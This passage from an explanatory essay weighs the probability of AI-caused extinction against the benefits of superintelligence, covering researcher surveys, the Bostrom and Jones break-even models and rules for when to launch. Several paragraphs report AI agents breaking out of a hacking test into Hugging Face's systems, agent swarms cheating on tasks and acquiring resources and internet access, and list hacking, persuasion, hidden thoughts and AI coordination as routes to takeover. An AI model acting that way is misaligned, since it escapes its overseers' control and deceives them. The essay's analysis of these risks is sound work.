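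However, the median in the third row of the table is twice the median in the second, which is odd. If people lose control of AI and die out, AI has caused their extinction, so the outcome in the third row cannot be more probable than the one in the second. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be due to chance, or to people's common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The same gap appeared in 2023 among several times as many people, so chance is now the weaker explanation.

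Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. For being able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of other improbable events.

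People with different expertise also give different answers. The same 2022 study included 88 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the study's AI specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the audience of a public event at Harvard, who gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and they answered more than two years later.

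The published figures from AI researchers are now rather old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, while only 9% saw more risks than benefits. Seeing more benefits than risks is compatible with serious worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

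*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The study put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Its result adds little independent evidence, since models learn from what people write.

### A coin flip, near-certainty and denial

Individual estimates cover almost the whole scale, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns that some people mean extinction and others any permanent loss of control. The figures given by one person can also vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Axios' *AI's extinction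 debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate as 10% to 20%.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he is not claiming precision. He chose the figure because he expects several basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks an AI could kill everyone with four skills, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises as hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. Companies deliberately train AI for very similar abilities.

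The four skills explain how an AI might succeed, but people still dispute whether it would try and whether anyone would stop it. The coin flip is less convincing for these questions, because not knowing an answer does not make the odds even. Someone who knows nothing about a newly discovered asteroid should not give it a 50% chance of hitting Earth, since there are far more ways to miss than to hit. Nobody can make a similar count of the ways AI could go well or badly. Irving's critics may reply that humanity normally survives new technologies, while more pessimistic writers think extinction is the normal result of building something smarter than ourselves.

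Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), belong to the second group. They argue that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first claim, they cite the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing a match against the best. Their forecast applies only if AI is built with methods like today's, and they think governments could still prevent the catastrophe.

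A chain of this kind needs great confidence in every link. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If each step in MIRI's argument is 99% likely, the whole chain is about 96% likely. This calculation can understate the risk of catastrophe, because AI might cause one by a route outside the chain, for instance if a dictator controls it. But someone who thinks each of MIRI's steps is only likely has no reason to share its near-certainty.

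Newport holds the careful version of the view that "There is no asteroid". He thinks the leading companies cannot build superintelligence because many key inventions are still missing. In September 2026 he predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example is from that July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's computers during a hacking test. Newport thinks OpenAI was negligent because it took a common technology, added dangerous features and removed restrictions, which he likens to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway.

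Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe the same summer very differently. In their account, swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and chose leaders. They also write that Anthropic's model Mythos could hack as well as a nation state by March. A careless company may have let the agents out, but what the agents did next is still evidence about how such systems behave.

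Newport's denial has become harder to defend as models have improved. One of his readers objected that the best models had gone from almost completely failing ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, to solving it within months. AI systems now solve long-standing mathematical problems and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research partly because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed.

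None of this is superintelligence, and some essential invention may still be missing. But Newport also needs a reason to think that neither people nor the models helping them will find it soon, and his essay mostly just asserts this. Even a confident sceptic should allow for error. Someone who is 90% sure that Newport is right, and who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe if he is wrong, would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the same as the median researcher's estimate.

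### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The lack of an existential catastrophe from AI so far is little reassurance about superintelligence, because nobody has built one. A statistical rule of thumb says that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 safe flights, for example, the chance of a crash on the next flight is probably under 1%. The rule gives no upper limit when there have been no trials, as with superintelligence.

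Unlike an aircraft crash, human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so every record that people can ever read shows survival, whether they were safe or merely lucky. If a technology carried a 10% risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving 20 years of it would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If people did survive, they would look back on a spotless record and might conclude that the technology was harmless.

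Philosophers disagree about how much our survival so far tells us about the risk of catastrophe, given that we could not have observed our own extinction. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death either, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a long period of survival is some evidence that the danger is small, because survival would be much less surprising if it were. But nobody knows how many times catastrophe could have happened during that period, and none of those occasions involved superintelligence.

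An impact that had wiped out our ancestors would have left nobody to find the crater, so craters alone could lead astronomers to underestimate the risk. Astronomers can partly avoid this problem by also looking for asteroids in the sky and estimating how often large ones strike. People who study AI have to rely on failures that leave survivors, such as the attack on Hugging Face. They can learn from those failures that systems break out of their restrictions, but not whether people could stop a much more capable system that did the same.

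### Does an expert's 10% deserve an astronomer's weight?

There are good reasons not to give the two figures equal weight. NASA and ESA worked from shared observations and known physics, and their peak estimates for 2024 YR4 were 3.1% and 2.8%. AI experts who read the same arguments gave estimates that differ by a factor of about 10,000. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and one of the respondents' predictions already looks wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. They underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but that doesn't show whether their figure for extinction is too high or too low.

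An astronomer's probability, however, also reflects ignorance. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was always going to miss Earth, and the 3.1% chance of impact described what astronomers knew at the time. An AI researcher's 10% is also a degree of belief, but based on much less evidence. AI Impacts argues that governments cannot avoid such guesses, since any decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on one. A company that builds at full speed is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept, even if it never states a number. The surveys also show that some people who work on AI take the risk of extinction seriously.

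The greatest practical difference is that waiting may not improve the estimate for AI. Farnocchia could advise patience over 2024 YR4 because he knew that better measurements would come years before any impact. Irving expects no such measurements for AI. If he is right, a poor estimate is no reason to delay precautions, because it may not improve in time. If he is wrong, and researchers can learn to test whether a system is safe, people should pay for those tests before making any decision that depends on a precise figure.

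A rough estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is good enough to decide whether the danger deserves attention. NASA issues formal warnings at a 1% chance of impact, even for an object that could at worst destroy a city, and the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something close to it at 5%. A rough estimate can also justify work on reducing the risk. Gowers calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk started at 5% or 50%, although the size of that reduction is itself a guess.

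Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too imprecise to settle close decisions. Someone who hears "10%" can check whether an argument still holds at 1% and at 50%. Arguments for more safety research usually do. But an argument for building superintelligence that holds at 5% and fails at 10% depends on a difference no larger than the one AI Impacts produced by rewording its question.

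## Setting the benefits against the risk

Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, deciding whether to build superintelligence would require weighing the benefits, because a risk that is foolish to take for a small gain may be worth taking for a large one. The simplest calculations compare only building it now with never building it. They leave out waiting for safer methods, so they cannot show whether building now is better than waiting.

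### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value. If the real risk is lower, building has the higher expected value. The metal-rich asteroid would bring the nearby town either a gain of $20 million or a loss of $300 million. If *p* is the probability of disaster, the expected value of letting it come, in millions of dollars, is

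20(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 20 − 320*p*.

If deflection leaves the town as it was, the two choices are equally good at *p* = 20/320, or about 6%. If the town will suffer a $15 million flood unless the metal pays for a dam, they are equally good at *p* = 35/320, or about 11%. The town's actual risk of 10% lies between these figures, so changing the baseline reversed the decision.

Money is a poor measure of a catastrophe that kills everyone, so writers on AI usually count years of life or well-being. Let *V*₁ be the value of the future if people build the technology and it goes well, and *V*₀ the value of the future if they never build it. Immediate death for everyone counts as zero. Building then has the higher expected value if (1 − *p*)*V*₁ is greater than *V*₀, which means

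*p* < 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio between the values of the two futures. If success would make the future twice as valuable, the break-even risk is 50%. It is 90% if success would make the future ten times as valuable, and just under 5% if success would make it only 5% more valuable.

### Bostrom's limit of 97%

Bostrom measures value by the years of life that people now alive can expect. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that the average person has roughly 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone whose annual risk never changed could expect to live for 1 divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence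 therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of 97%, a person has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. That averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have had.

The result does not depend much on the figure of 1,400, which some readers of the paper criticised as arbitrary. A life expectancy of 200 years would still give a limit of 80%, and one of 14,000 years would give 99.7%. The limit falls much further if superintelligence does not defeat ageing. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, for example, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

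Bostrom also gives a general form, which allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a success, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be weights for how good a year of life is in each case. Building then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

With equal quality and death rates of 1/1,400 and 1/40, this gives 97% again. Bostrom's results for other cases are as follows.

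| Quality of life after success | Break-even risk if life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Break-even risk if it rises from 40 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life has little effect on the limit if superintelligence makes lives very long, but a large effect if the medical gain is modest. It is also the hardest input to measure. Demographers can estimate a death rate, but nobody can show that life after superintelligence would be ten times as good as life now. Someone who assumes it would be can reach a limit above 90% with only 20 extra years of life.

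### What an average life expectancy hides

Bostrom's formula uses average life expectancy, so it doesn't account for how the gains are distributed. Suppose superintelligence succeeds, but only one person in ten receives the rejuvenating treatment, while everyone else keeps the 40 years they had. Average life expectancy would be (0.1 × 1,400) + (0.9 × 40) = 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra life, so any risk of death would be too high for them.

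Even if everyone received the same treatment, some people would have reason to accept more risk than others. If the treatment added 20 years to every life, a young adult with 60 years left would break even at a risk of 1 − 60/80, or 25%, and an old man with five years left at 1 − 5/25, or 80%. Bostrom thinks that the poor and the miserable, like the old and the sick, should generally prefer an earlier launch.

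The formula also treats death as the worst possible result. One critic in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper objects that the people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If a catastrophe counted as −1,400 years of good life instead of zero, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom points to a possible error in the other direction, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. In that case, people could tolerate a higher probability of building one.

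Another critic asks why the baseline contains so little medical progress. Bostrom considers a sharp fall in death rates without superintelligence, but does not estimate how likely it is. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 96%. But if superintelligence could also raise it only to 60 years, it would add nothing, and the break-even risk would fall from 33% to zero. Anyone who cites the smaller medical benefits of AI therefore needs to show that people could not get them without AI.

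### Jones's choice between growth and extinction

Many of the benefits people expect from AI are economic, and extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify.

Jones imagines a social planner, an idealised decision-maker who maximises the well-being of the whole population. In his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a constant risk of human extinction, which Jones sets at 1% and then at 2%. He calls these values "completely made up" and uses them only as illustrations. The planner chooses how many years to run the AI before shutting it down. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at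 once, and that survivors keep their higher income for ever.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra income is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the annual risk of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, the planner should continue while

*v* < *g*/*δ*.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner starts the AI and runs it until people have become rich enough for *v* to reach 10. With a 2% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 5, which *v* already exceeds, so the planner never starts the AI.

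How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that each further unit of income adds less well-being than the one before. Economists describe how quickly the benefit falls away with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or *γ* (gamma). In Jones's model, the well-being that a person gets from consumption *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1,

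where *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death.

When *γ* is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and well-being has no upper limit. The value of life then rises very slowly. For *v* to go from 6 to 10, the natural logarithm of consumption must rise by 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67%, so the planner accepts roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction.

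When *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Present consumption gives a well-being of 6, doubling it gives 6.5, and no amount can give more than 7. The planner is therefore risking nearly all the well-being people could ever have for a small gain. The value of life reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction. When *γ* is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts about 2%.

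Poor people have more to gain. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. That person would want to start the AI even at the 2% annual risk that a planner for the average American rejects. The same technology could therefore be worth the risk for poor countries but not for rich ones, provided that poor countries received the growth.

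Jones favours values of *γ* above 1, as economists usually do. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income, which he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports his caution with a different model, in which the danger of extinction grows with consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner in this model tolerates very little of that danger, however much AI accelerates growth.

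### Why longer life raises the limit

In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or in an extreme case income becomes infinite immediately. Jones then repeats the calculation assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

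| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite income | Infinite income and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2, making everyone infinitely rich raises the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Infinite income lifts well-being from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or one in seven, if incomes otherwise stayed as they are. But once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that improvement anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

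Doubling life expectancy has a much larger effect because, as Jones says, longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, and the value of extra years isn't capped as the value of extra income is. Jones discounts future well-being at an effective rate of 1% a year, and the 1% death rate brings the total to 2%, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. Doubling life expectancy halves the death rate, which raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The break-even risk from longer life is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if nobody becomes richer.

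Jones makes the same calculation as Bostrom but adds discounting. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of 50%. The two headline figures differ greatly mainly because Bostrom assumes that lives become 35 times longer, while Jones assumes that they become twice as long and discounts the distant years.

However, both calculations may overstate the value of the extra years. Apart from discounting, Jones assumes that people's second century is as good for them as their first. Someone who thinks a life of 100 years already contains most of what makes living worthwhile should accept less risk to double it.

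### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives, so extinction is a far greater loss than the remaining years of about eight billion people.

Bostrom himself took the impersonal view in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, arguing that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time, and raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would gain 1% of it in expectation.

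The impersonal view need not always forbid building superintelligence. If people never built it, future generations might lose its benefits too. If those benefits were large enough, never building it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

A small example shows how much the result depends on what future people stand to gain. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 people will be born for each person alive today. At the present birth rate, this would take about 6,500 years, a short time for a species. Suppose also that each of these people would live 80 years without superintelligence. Applying Bostrom's formula to everyone's years of life gives these limits.

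| Whose years count | What future people gain from success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Not counted | 97% |
| Future people as well, at one-tenth weight | Nothing | 62% |
| Future people as well, at full weight | Nothing | 14% |
| Future people as well, at full weight | Lives of 1,400 years | 94% |

If future people would live equally well without superintelligence, building it puts their lives at risk for a benefit that goes only to the present generation. If they outnumber people alive now by ten to one and their lives count equally, the 14% limit would fall below 2%. But if superintelligence is the only way they could live for 1,400 years, they have nearly as much reason as people alive now to want it built.

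Jones found a similar reversal when he made his planner care more about the future. With infinite income and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not extend life. If AI doubled life expectancy, it rose from 30.4% to 91.2%. These figures assume that a society that declines AI will never find another way to halve its death rate, which is hard to believe over thousands of years. Someone who expects future people to get most of the benefits eventually, with or without AI, should use a limit much closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth.

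Critics of Bostrom's paper have mostly attacked his choice of the person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation omits things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another critic proposed testing it on a case where everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but it would not shorten the life of anyone now alive, so the 97% calculation would show no loss.

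Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately, though he would not defend it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments spend much less on problems such as nuclear waste than on comforts for their present citizens. One of his defenders cited a survey in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not regard it as uniquely bad.

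This evidence suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to human extinction. Even weak concern for future generations can lower the limit considerably. In the example above, giving future people one-tenth of the weight of existing people reduces the limit from 97% to 62%, and longer futures would reduce it further.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also illustrates the gap between humanity's interests and those of individuals. Its author was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival would have reason to take even greater risks.

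People who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree that reducing the danger is valuable. In Bostrom's simple model, each percentage point of risk lowers every person's life expectancy by 14 years. Reducing the risk from 10% to 5% would therefore add 70 years, more than most people alive today have left. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the amounts people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

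### Killing 97% of people for the sake of 3%

One reader based an objection on Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population that dies. Suppose someone could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the present 40, so by the simple formula the killing would be an improvement, even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

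Killing 97% of people would leave about 240 million who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% risk of extinction is even worse. The killing would still be unacceptable if a lottery chose the survivors, even though everyone would then have the same chance of survival as in Bostrom's gamble.

Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and it leaves out distribution and diminishing marginal utility. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. A lottery with equal chances for everyone still produces very unequal outcomes, with most people dead and a few living for centuries.

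The point about diminishing marginal utility is correct but does not help much. In the simple model, a life of 1,400 years is worth exactly 35 times as much as one of 40 years. Bostrom recognises that few people value their lives this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. His later models use a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. If that coefficient applies to the whole length of a life, the break-even risk becomes

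1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 93%.

The corresponding deal would kill 93% of people instead of 97%, and hardly anyone would think that made it acceptable. The objection also applies, at lower levels of risk, to Bostrom's models with delay. In one of them, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, safety work reduces it by 5% a year, and the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 32%. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest, which would still be an atrocity.

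A better reply appeals to distribution. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to prefer the gamble to the mass killing, because in the gamble everybody lives or everybody dies. But Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours building sooner, since the old and the sick have the least to lose. Considering distribution can therefore increase the risk worth taking in his models.

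The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is less convincing. Companies that launched a superintelligence would be doing something they believed might kill everyone, not just letting nature take its course. People who had not agreed to the gamble could object to it even if it raised their life expectancy.

The objection shows that a higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify an action, because the average ignores who dies, how they die, and whether anyone comes after them. Bostrom partly agrees, saying that his paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The objection does not prove that a 97% risk would be wrong in every circumstance, since even a small chance of survival is worth taking when everyone would otherwise soon die.

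### What the valuable asteroid would have to carry

Suppose a large asteroid has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the figure Tegmark uses, and people must either deflect it now or let it come. They can recover its cargo only if they let it come and it misses. Whether they should deflect it depends on how valuable the cargo is and whose interests count.

If the asteroid carries only metals that would raise economic growth to 10% a year, Jones's planner should deflect it when *γ* is 2, because its risk exceeds the break-even risk of 4.9%. With almost logarithmic utility, the break-even risk is 35%, and the planner should let the asteroid come. If it also carried a drug that doubled life expectancy, the break-even risk would be at least 26% for every value of *γ* in Jones's table, so the planner should let it come even when *γ* is 3. But someone who gives full weight to a long line of future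 generations, and expects them to live equally well without the drug, should still deflect the asteroid.

The comet that Peter Isherwell wants to mine in *Don't Look Up* offers wealth but not longer life. Even if its minerals made everyone infinitely rich, a planner with *γ* = 2 should let him try only if his plan had less than about a 7% chance of failing. Nobody could promise that, because his technology is untested. Amodei hopes AI will cure diseases, and that kind of benefit can justify a larger risk.

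But Amodei's argument supports building superintelligence only if the cures require it. Medical researchers already use AI that is much less dangerous. If such tools could double life expectancy, people would gain those extra years without superintelligence, which might then add little except income. With *γ* at 2 and 10% growth, the break-even risk would then be close to Jones's 4.9%, almost the same as the median AI researcher's 5% estimate of the danger.

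## Choosing between building now, waiting and stopping

People who decline to build superintelligence today can still build it later. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, the one-time danger of introducing the technology. But during the wait, people keep dying of disease, and a nuclear war or some other disaster may happen. These dangers make up the background risk. The best time to build depends on how fast the transition risk falls and how fast the background risk accumulates.

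### A rule for the best moment

Suppose that superintelligence built today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that safety work cuts this risk at a rate of 10% a year. Suppose also that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. After a year's wait, the risk is about 45%, so the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of nearly 10%. This outweighs the loss of the 2.5% of people who die that year before they can benefit, so the wait is worthwhile. After nine years, the risk is about 20%. Another year would raise the chance of success only from about 80% to 82%, which is no longer enough to make up for the deaths.

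To put this generally, let *m* be the background hazard, the chance per year of being lost before the launch. Let *p* be the risk from AI and *r* the rate at which it falls. The chance of surviving until year *t* is *e*^(−*mt*), and the chance that a launch then goes well is 1 − *p*. If success is worth far more than the years before it, the best date is the one that makes the product of these two chances as large as possible. Waiting slightly longer reduces the product at the rate *m* and increases it at the rate *rp*/(1 − *p*). The two effects balance when

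*m* = *rp*/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and build once it falls to it. With *m* = 1/40 and *r* = 10%, the level is 0.025/0.125, or 20%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(50/20)/0.1, or about nine years, to fall to 20%.

If safety work continues, people told to wait three years under such a rule won't necessarily get the same advice a year later, because the risk will be lower by then. A reader of Bostrom's paper on timing had worried that they would, so the launch would never happen. Bostrom thinks the delay could be endless for a different reason. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

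### Which deaths count as background

A hazard of one in 40 counts the deaths of individuals. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would count only events that end humanity, because when individuals die, others live on and can still reach the better future. The natural risk of extinction is roughly one in a million per year. The rule then gives

*p* = 0.000001/0.100001 ≈ 0.001%,

and the risk takes ln(50/0.001)/0.1, or about 108 years, to fall that far.

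Both calculations start from the same 50% risk and the same rate of safety progress. Changing only which deaths count as background lengthens the wait from nine years to 108 and makes the acceptable risk 20,000 times smaller. Doubling the speed of safety work has a much smaller effect, shortening the nine-year wait to seven and a half years and the 108-year wait to 58. Two people can therefore agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether their own generation should build superintelligence.

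### Superintelligence as protection from other dangers

Some people want superintelligence soon because it could prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. In their version of the asteroid comparison, AI is the deflection mission. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) tests this argument with estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about one in a million from asteroids, one in 10,000 from all natural dangers together, one in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

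Together with other environmental damage, these dangers come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If so, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and a million times the yearly risk from asteroids alone. Even if a year of research removed only a hundredth of a percentage point, the delay would still remove about three times as much risk as it added.

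The dangers from other new technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics this century at one in 30, and McAleese adds the other technological dangers on Ord's list to reach about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese infers that building superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if these dangers are greater than the danger from AI, or growing. But the decision about when to build depends on how much each year of delay changes the risk. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, far less than the one percentage point of AI risk that McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove.

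The dangers may not be spread evenly over time, however. If a deadly technology is about to arrive, a superintelligence built first might guard against it. Suppose people face an 8% risk from biotechnology and then a 10% risk from AI. Their total risk is 1 − (0.92 × 0.9), or about 17%. If AI came first and made biotechnology safe, their total risk would be only 10%. But rushing leaves less time for alignment research. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the AI risk, the advantage disappears when AI has to be built about seven years early. McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, a policy called differential technological development, though he admits that it would take a lot of coordination.

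Using these hazards in the timing rule, with the same 50% starting risk and 10% rate of safety progress, gives the following results.

| What counts as background | Hazard per year | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of individuals | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Existential catastrophes, including those from new technologies | 0.08% | 0.8% | 41 years |
| Existential catastrophes from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.03% | 74 years |
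| Natural extinction only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 108 years |

Protecting humanity from extinction is therefore a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but a weak reason to build it within a few years. The case for building soon rests almost entirely on preventing the deaths of individuals. Disasters that humanity would survive are an intermediate case. Bostrom points out that a big nuclear war would be devastating for people now alive even if civilisation later recovered.

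### When stopping is better than waiting

The rule assumes that success is worth far more than the years before it. That may be reasonable for a person with 40 years left to live. It is doubtful for humanity as a whole, which could expect to last about a million years if natural extinction were the only danger. Without the assumption, the best risk at launch becomes

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*) × (1 − *V*₀/*V*₁),

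where *V*₀ and *V*₁ are again the values of the future without superintelligence and after a success, and the second factor is the break-even risk. At Bostrom's 97% the answer hardly changes. If success would make humanity's future only 5% more valuable, the acceptable risk is about a twentieth of what the simple rule gives.

If successfully building superintelligence would add nothing, the acceptable risk is zero and people should never build it. They should also stop for good if safety work stalls while the risk is still above the break-even level, because then neither building nor waiting does any good. A permanent ban therefore needs a stronger argument than a long delay does. Its supporters must show that superintelligence has little to offer or that nobody will ever make it safe enough. Few people seem to want a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration,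 but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### How the best delay varies

Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, counting only people alive now. Here are some of his results, with the risk at which launching becomes the best choice under his formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
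|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader who recalculated the figures found the error, and the formula confirms it.)

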